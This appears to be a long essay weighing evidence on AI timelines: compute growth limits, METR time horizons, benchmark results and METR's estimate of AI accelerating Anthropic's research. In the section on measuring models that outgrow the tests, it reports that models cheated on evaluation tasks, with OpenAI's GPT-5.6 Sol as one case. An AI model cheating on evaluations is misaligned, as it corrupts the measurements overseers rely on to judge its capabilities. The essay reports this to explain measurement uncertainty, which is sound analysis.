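Developers cannot keep increasing their spending at this rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a while they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use more than 80% of it after five years. From then on, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Finance is already tightening, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by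 Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

Chips and electricity may run short even if companies have the money to buy them. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI already takes about half of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity, so chipmakers can double AI production only once more by displacing phone chips and other products. After that they need new factories, which depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chip output might grow by 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, total compute would grow by about 56% a year, compared with threefold or more recently. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would bring that to 40%.

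Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, since a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. That would put the first trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown has yet to appear in spending. That article assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold.

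Developers could overcome some of these limits if AI earned trillions of dollars. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times the usual price for it. Data centres can also be built quickly; xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The leading developers' revenue, about $100 billion a year, has more than tripled annually since 2022. But Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* notes that one would naturally expect growth to slow as these companies approach the size of the world's largest firms. AI that earned several trillion dollars a year would probably be close to transformative already, so revenue could help overcome these limits only if AI became nearly transformative before developers ran short of money.

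These limits affect the later years of a forecast more than the next few. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2030 and threefold a year afterwards. A forecaster who thinks the compute needed for transformative AI is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude would give a 47% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, with a median in 2031. A forecaster who spreads the probability over the next 20 orders of magnitude would give 24%, with a median in 2042. Without the slowdown, the first forecaster's median would be only about four months earlier, but the second's would be in 2035. For both, the probability assigned to each year is about 60% lower after 2030 than before.

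This shape raises the chance of early AGI even for someone who accepts the consensus total. The expert panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If that probability is spread evenly over the 24 years from 2027, 7% falls before the end of 2030. If each of the first four years is instead about two and a half times as likely as each later year, as in the example, the figure rises to 13%, while the total by 2050 stays the same.

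The argument from limited room to grow supports moving probability from the 2030s and 2040s into the next few years, but not raising the total. It equally supports expecting a long wait if those years pass without transformative AI. 80,000 Hours, which uses the argument to support short timelines, gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a later arrival before 2036 and 30% for everything else. It warns that these odds can move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

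### Whether growth has already slowed

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much compute went into most models released in 2026. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so its trend of fivefold annual growth mostly describes earlier years. If the record for training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

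The little that OpenAI and its chip supplier have disclosed about GPT-6 Astra, released that month, suggests a smaller run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling the model's training the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip did the work of two and a half of Nvidia's older H100s and ran at 30% of its peak speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, or 1.7 × 10²⁷ in nine. The estimate is crude because Brockman gave no upper limit on the number of chips, and lower-precision arithmetic could double the result. Another company may have trained a larger model.

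Construction data also suggest slower growth in training compute than fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute now grows only threefold a year, and efficiency still grows threefold, effective compute grows ninefold a year and takes 4.9 years to rise 50,000-fold, compared with four years if training compute grows fivefold. A forecaster using the fivefold trend should probably add most of that 0.9-year difference to their timeline.

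GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. From September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training so effective that developers could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now produce a model as good as one that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was short of time and suitable data, so it applied the new methods to a smaller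 model.

Developers can make this saving only once. They could increase post-training tenfold every few months while it was a tiny part of the compute budget, but 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning, the main method of training models to reason, now uses most of the training compute. Further increases therefore require a larger total budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the size of the Astra run fits that prediction.

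The episode still weakens the first premise. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, and the fivefold annual trend followed the largest models, which were not always the best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic efficiency from capability scores, so any progress that training compute doesn't explain counts as better algorithms. A defender of the premise can attribute the difference to efficiency, but effective compute measured this way rises with capability almost by definition, so extrapolating it adds little to extrapolating capability directly. The growth in training compute is independent evidence, and at the old rate it alone would be about 600-fold in four years.

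The philosopher Toby Ord said in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The limits on post-training and on the length of training runs both make this plausible. If growth in the earlier example drops to threefold a year at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, one forecaster's chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 falls from 47% to 26%, and the other's falls from 24% to 13%. The date of the slowdown therefore matters far more than the disputed efficiency estimates.

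There was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities was still rising at the rate it had kept since late 2024, and the two leading developers were still multiplying their spending. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts the sharper slowdown after 2028. It expects pre-training compute to grow only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year, and training data to become increasingly scarce. The end of 2028 seems a better central guess for when the slowdown starts than 2027 or 2030, but a careful forecaster would give all three some weight.

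### Abilities that more compute may not supply

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that larger language models will reach human-level intelligence. In 2022 he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency, and GPT-4 later answered it easily. LeCun said in 2025 that AGI was "several years" away, but in September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The two statements are compatible if he expects another method to succeed.

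His failed example shows that it is risky to name a specific thing language models will never do, but not that they can learn everything. Today's models do not keep learning from experience as an employee does, they need far more examples than people do, and developers have trouble training them on long, ill-defined tasks whose results nobody can check quickly. If some of these weaknesses persist at any scale, no amount of compute will be enough with present methods. If the forecaster who gave 47% by the end of 2030 thought there was a 30% chance of this, and no chance of a new method in time, she would have to lower her figure to 33%.

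New methods do appear, however. 80,000 Hours counts a new source of progress every year or two, and a fundamental advance, such as the transformer, about once a decade. If fundamental advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next four years is about a third, though it might not be the missing one. The missing idea, if there is one, is probably more likely to turn up while compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review which found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test.

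## The case from trends in what AI systems can do

A forecaster can measure what successive AI systems can do, fit a trend to the results and extend it. This is more direct than forecasting from computing power, which matters because of what it lets AI systems do. The forecaster doesn't have to guess how much computing power transformative AI needs, but does have to guess what test result would show that it had arrived and whether the trend will last until then.

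Most tests are too short-lived to show a long-term trend. A new benchmark is often too hard for every model when it appears and too easy for all of them a year or two later, and its scores can't be linked to those of its successor. METR found a way around this in 2025. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR rated each task by how long a skilled person takes to finish it, which puts a one-second question and a full day of programming on the same scale.

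### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the calculation:

1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
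2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

We can write the curve as

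P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives its 80% horizon as one hour. Those two points make k about 0.56, and the same curve would cross 90% at only 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

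The time horizon measures how hard tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The time horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
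|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

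The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' values by up to about a quarter, so the 2025 figures may be somewhat high.

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January data give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The 89-day figure is based on fewer than a dozen models, so one unusual result can change it noticeably.

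Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

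Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but a forecaster should expect the next change of tasks to move the trend again.

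A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes much of the remaining acceleration to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027 as that expansion slowed. If Faisal's figure is right, that return had not happened by November. The post also argues that anyone who thinks AGI won't arrive in the late 2020s must believe either that the pace will soon drop or that models can master these tests without being AGI, but a defender of the consensus can reasonably believe both.

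### From a day's work to a year's

A time horizon must double log₂(target/start) times to reach a target. Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach a work-month of 167 hours and 7.4 to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. The dates in the table are the model's release date plus the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | 89 days | 4 months | 7 months |
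|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50% | work-month | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Opus 4.6: 12 hours at 50% | work-year | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Opus 4.6: 1 hour at 80% | work-year | 11.0 | October 2028 | October 2029 | June 2032 |
| Mythos Preview: 4 hours at 80% | work-month | 5.4 | July 2027 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Mythos Preview: 4 hours at 80% | work-year | 9.0 | June 2028 | April 2029 | June 2031 |

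Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at four hours, the longest on METR's chart before the November update.

The success threshold matters about as much as the doubling time. With four-month doublings, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when the trend projected from Opus 4.6 reaches work-year tasks by more than 14 months. At the 50% threshold, an 89-day doubling time brings that date forward by eight months, and a seven-month doubling time delays it by 22 months. Which threshold to use depends on the work. A 50% success rate is useful when someone can easily check the result and try again, but much less useful when failures are harmful or hard to notice.

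Small choices of definition and rounding also move the dates. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by Fox, starts from the same 12 hours and seven-month doubling time but expects year-long tasks only in 2031. Its dates fit a year of 8,760 hours, counted around the clock, which is two doublings longer than a work-year and adds about 15 months. METR rounds 196 days, or about 6.4 months, up to seven months. Using the exact figure moves the date for work-year-long tasks from May 2030 to January 2030.

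The November results allow a rough check. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. If the horizon then doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-year in May 2028, two months earlier than in the four-month row for Opus 4.6. The agreement is encouraging, though the 12-hour and 40-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks.

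It is much less clear what a system with a work-year horizon could do. Fox suggests that people might be able to split even very complex problems into year-long pieces, in which case such a system could solve almost anything in its field. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The required horizon, like the compute requirement, is a judgement that no measurement can yet confirm.

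Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. But if the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability keeps doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's level, it won't reach a work-year until October 2029. His forecast therefore also depends on the doublings speeding up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, including mathematics, science and autonomous driving, but the horizons differ greatly between fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by combining 37 benchmarks into a single score for each model.

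Epoch AI estimates how capable every model is and how hard every benchmark is at the same time, using the relationship

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models don't have to take the same tests. If one took an easy test in 2023, another took a hard test in 2026 and a third took both, the third model connects them. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

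The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth sped up by about 90% after April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. METR's time horizons began to grow faster around the same time.

The ECI fits the four-month estimate of the doubling time better than the competing estimates of 89 days and seven months. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 15 points a year implies three doublings a year, or one every four months. This evidence is only partly independent, because the ECI and the horizon follow the same models, and both are dominated by coding and mathematics, which developers put a lot of effort into improving. If other abilities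 are improving more slowly, both measures could miss it.

### A jump, a steeper slope or a steepening one

When a model beats the trend, progress may have jumped once and then resumed its old pace, become permanently faster, or begun to keep accelerating. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts. A one-off jump of one doubling brings the forecast dates of later milestones forward by one doubling time, while permanently halving the doubling time halves the remaining wait.

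Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster needs at least two results to tell a one-off jump from a faster pace, and at least three to tell whether the pace is still increasing. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months, and a new model is one doubling ahead of the trend. That result fits all three explanations. If the next model, four months later, is still one doubling ahead, there was a one-off jump. If it is two doublings ahead, the pace has increased. A third model would then show whether the new pace is steady (three doublings ahead) or still increasing (four or more).

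Real measurements are imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. Some of this uncertainty cancels out when two models take the same tasks, but a lead of one doubling can still easily be luck.

There is enough data to apply the test to the 2024 acceleration. If GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes had doubled every seven months, the best models would have reached about 36 minutes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, an hour when GPT-5 did and 1.8 hours when Opus 4.6 did. The measured horizons were 1.7, 3.5 and 6.6 times as long. That ratio roughly doubled every six months, as it would if the trend had shifted to a steeper slope. After a one-off jump it would have stayed constant, and on a steepening slope it should have grown by a larger factor each time.

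The 80% horizons may have followed a different path. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise up to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and then a return to the old slope. That would be a one-off jump, perhaps from the early expansion of reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon weakens this reading, because it is four times as long as Opus 4.6's from only two months earlier. But it is a single result, so it could be a second one-off jump.

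Mythos Preview looked like a break in the trend when Anthropic announced it. Todd calculated that the model represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with competitors on some tests, or an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A developer cannot repeat an increase of that size every two months.

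The later public results fit Todd's explanations. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 on the ECI after 13 months, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump at Mythos, and a forum user, dprkay (2026), finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. So Mythos may have started a faster trend at Anthropic without visibly changing the pace of the frontier as a whole.

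Many short-timeline forecasters still expect the slope to steepen. Their reasoning, as Todd describes it, is that once an AI can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish a task that takes several weeks, it should need few new skills for one that takes several months. A commenter on his article objected that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature unaided isn't necessarily ready to plan a million-line project. The analogy is imperfect because an AI can learn from far more projects than any junior programmer, but it shows that longer tasks can require different skills.

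METR found that a steady exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. The most plausible reason for the growth rate to rise later would be AI speeding up its own development. The data ended before AI could have done much of that, so they don't settle whether the rate will rise.

### Tests that fell within months

The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when the benchmark launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43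 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Steady progress can also produce a rise that looks this sudden. If capability rises at a constant rate, the formula behind the ECI gives scores of 5% at launch, 26% after four months, 70% after eight and 94% after twelve, because the score changes fastest in the middle of the range. A rise from 26% to 70% in four months is therefore not enough to show that AI progress has sped up.

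ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard software. The odds of success (the score divided by the shortfall from 100%) roughly tripled every month in both periods. This is very fast growth, but the three results give no sign that the growth rate was increasing.

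ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified these scores. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a second score of 99.9% from the same day, using software that applies OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. The software around the model accounts for the entire 37-point difference. Anyone who compared Claude Opus 5's score with the higher of the two would wrongly attribute those 37 points to GPT-6 Astra itself.

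The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are harder to place on a trend. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it also credits with September's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. OpenAI acknowledges that results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run that check, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

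If even a modest share of these manuscripts hold up, they are strong evidence that AI can now do original mathematics. They give little evidence about the rate of progress, because no earlier model attempted the same problems under the same conditions. They also come from the company that built the model, whereas Epoch AI and ARC Prize run their own tests.

### Measuring models that outgrow the tests

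METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and the rest relied on estimates. Todd notes that the longest task was about 30 hours, so METR could not have used the suite to measure a work-month horizon. In May METR warned that any measured horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The data are therefore least precise at the recent end of the trend, where forecasters most need them.

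Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the software that runs the tests also affects the result. On the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with METR's old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of that change is chance, and all of the new values fell within the old intervals.

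Cheating by models has also made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR obtained three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and said the figures were not robust. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 of 100 ten-hour tasks and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. For a model whose success rate falls as gradually with task length as Opus 4.6's, the 50% time horizon would then range from about five to 21 hours, a difference of two doublings, or eight months of progress at the recent pace.

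The human times also have weaknesses. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for basing them on a very small and biased sample of people. METR itself thinks the times are probably too long, because contractors know less about a project than the people who normally work on it. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon and, with a four-month doubling time, move each date in the extrapolation four months later, without changing the slope. The slope would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is hard to rule out because most of the long times are estimates.

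METR tries to address the shortage of difficult tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore fits computer-checkable work much better than work that needs judgement.

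Adding longer tasks will not keep the measurements accurate if the trend continues. A tester working full-time needs a year to complete a 2,000-hour task, and if the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time. METR will have to rely increasingly on estimates of how long people would take, just as AI systems approach the horizons that matter most for the forecast.

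## The case from AI speeding up AI research

A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power or test scores assumes that AI research will keep its recent pace. The pace could rise, because AI systems now do some of the research. Better AI does more research, the research produces still better AI, and each round can take less time than the one before. This is called recursive self-improvement, though some people reserve the term for an AI that develops its successor without human help. Depending on how strong this feedback is, transformative AI could arrive anywhere from slightly to many years earlier than simple extrapolation suggests.

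### When the loop sustains itself

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Better AI can speed up AI research, but progress keeps accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and we measure the quality of its software by how much research those chips can do in a day. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software quality doubles r times:

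software quality ∝ (total research done so far)^r

Each doubling of quality requires total research to grow 2^(1/r)-fold, but the AI works twice as fast as it did one doubling earlier. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. If r is 0.5, they take 24, 48 and 96 months, and if r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. So the loop accelerates without new chips only if r is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles the research the same chips can do. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. It would eventually end, since no program can be improved forever, but AI might be far above human ability by then.

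Estimating r is hard because it requires a long record of both research effort and software progress, and published estimates of software progress alone differ several-fold. Developers also keep adding chips, which lets progress continue even when r is below 1 and the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. If the number of chips grows at a steady rate, fully automated research eventually improves software 1/(1 − r) times as fast as it would if better software didn't speed up research. For r = 0.5, that means twice as fast, with no further acceleration.

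### Why a large labour uplift can mean a small acceleration

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people who use it. Under the definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of four means that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Acceleration is how fast AI capabilities improve as a multiple of a stated earlier rate, and it is usually much smaller than labour uplift.

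Take a project that lasts ten weeks. People spend five of them writing code and analysing results, and for the other five they wait while experiments run. If AI makes the people 12 times as productive, their five weeks shrink to about three days, but the experiments still take five weeks. The project finishes 1.85 times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/u)

where p is the share of the schedule that people's work takes up and u is the labour uplift.

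| Share of the schedule that is people's work | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 12 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Even this overstates the effect on AI capabilities, because they also improve through larger training runs. If research and growth in training compute each account for half of progress, and only research becomes 1.85 times as fast, overall progress becomes 1.42 times as fast.

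The chips needed for experiments are the most obvious constraint. Training time is another, since a three-month run takes three months however quickly people planned it. The formula also assumes that AI helps equally with everything people do. If AI writes code 12 times as fast but can't help decide which experiments to run, those decisions limit the project's speed just as waiting does. Speeding up the automated tasks further then achieves little. In the example, raising the uplift from 6 to 12 increases the speed-up only from 1.71 to 1.85.

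Developers can ease these limits by trying ideas on smaller models, stopping failing experiments early, or choosing better experiments. An AI that picks experiments twice as informative as those people would pick effectively doubles the supply of chips for research. This is why some forecasters pay more attention to an AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, than to its coding ability.

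### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes the most figures on how far AI has automated its research, but most of them don't measure how much the research has sped up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, up from over 80% in May. That share can't rise much further, and it doesn't measure how useful the code was.

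Tom's Hardware describes two tests that come closer to research. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. When Anthropic asked successive models to make a piece of training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Faster training code reduces the need for chips, but the test uses code with room for improvement, and Anthropic has presumably tuned its real training software many times already. No outsider has audited these figures, which Anthropic released days after it filed to go public.

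The most relevant measure from a company is the share of research that Claude carries out from start to finish. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says that it rose from almost nothing earlier in 2026 to about a quarter in August, though people still supervised the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. The target shows what OpenAI's managers consider possible, but it is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

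### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute by field, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, and says that METR took no payment but used free AI access from Anthropic.

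METR first checked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up. It compared how fast scores grew before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

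METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and private data. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's team had not expected this, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on larger training runs would make a large acceleration unlikely without a remarkable increase in some other input.

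METR attributes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted. Scores also began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which is consistent with AI being the main cause. But the 80% is a guess, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

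METR thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If progress ran at about 1.9 times the old rate all year, the other causes must have faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew, which is possible but would be a coincidence. If instead the rate rose during the year, Anthropic is now moving faster than the average suggests. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen recently as one reason its estimate may be too low.

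Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because an individual's productivity isn't the company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the resulting speed-up in the table above ranges from 1.4 to 3.8.

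### Doubts about the measurement

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

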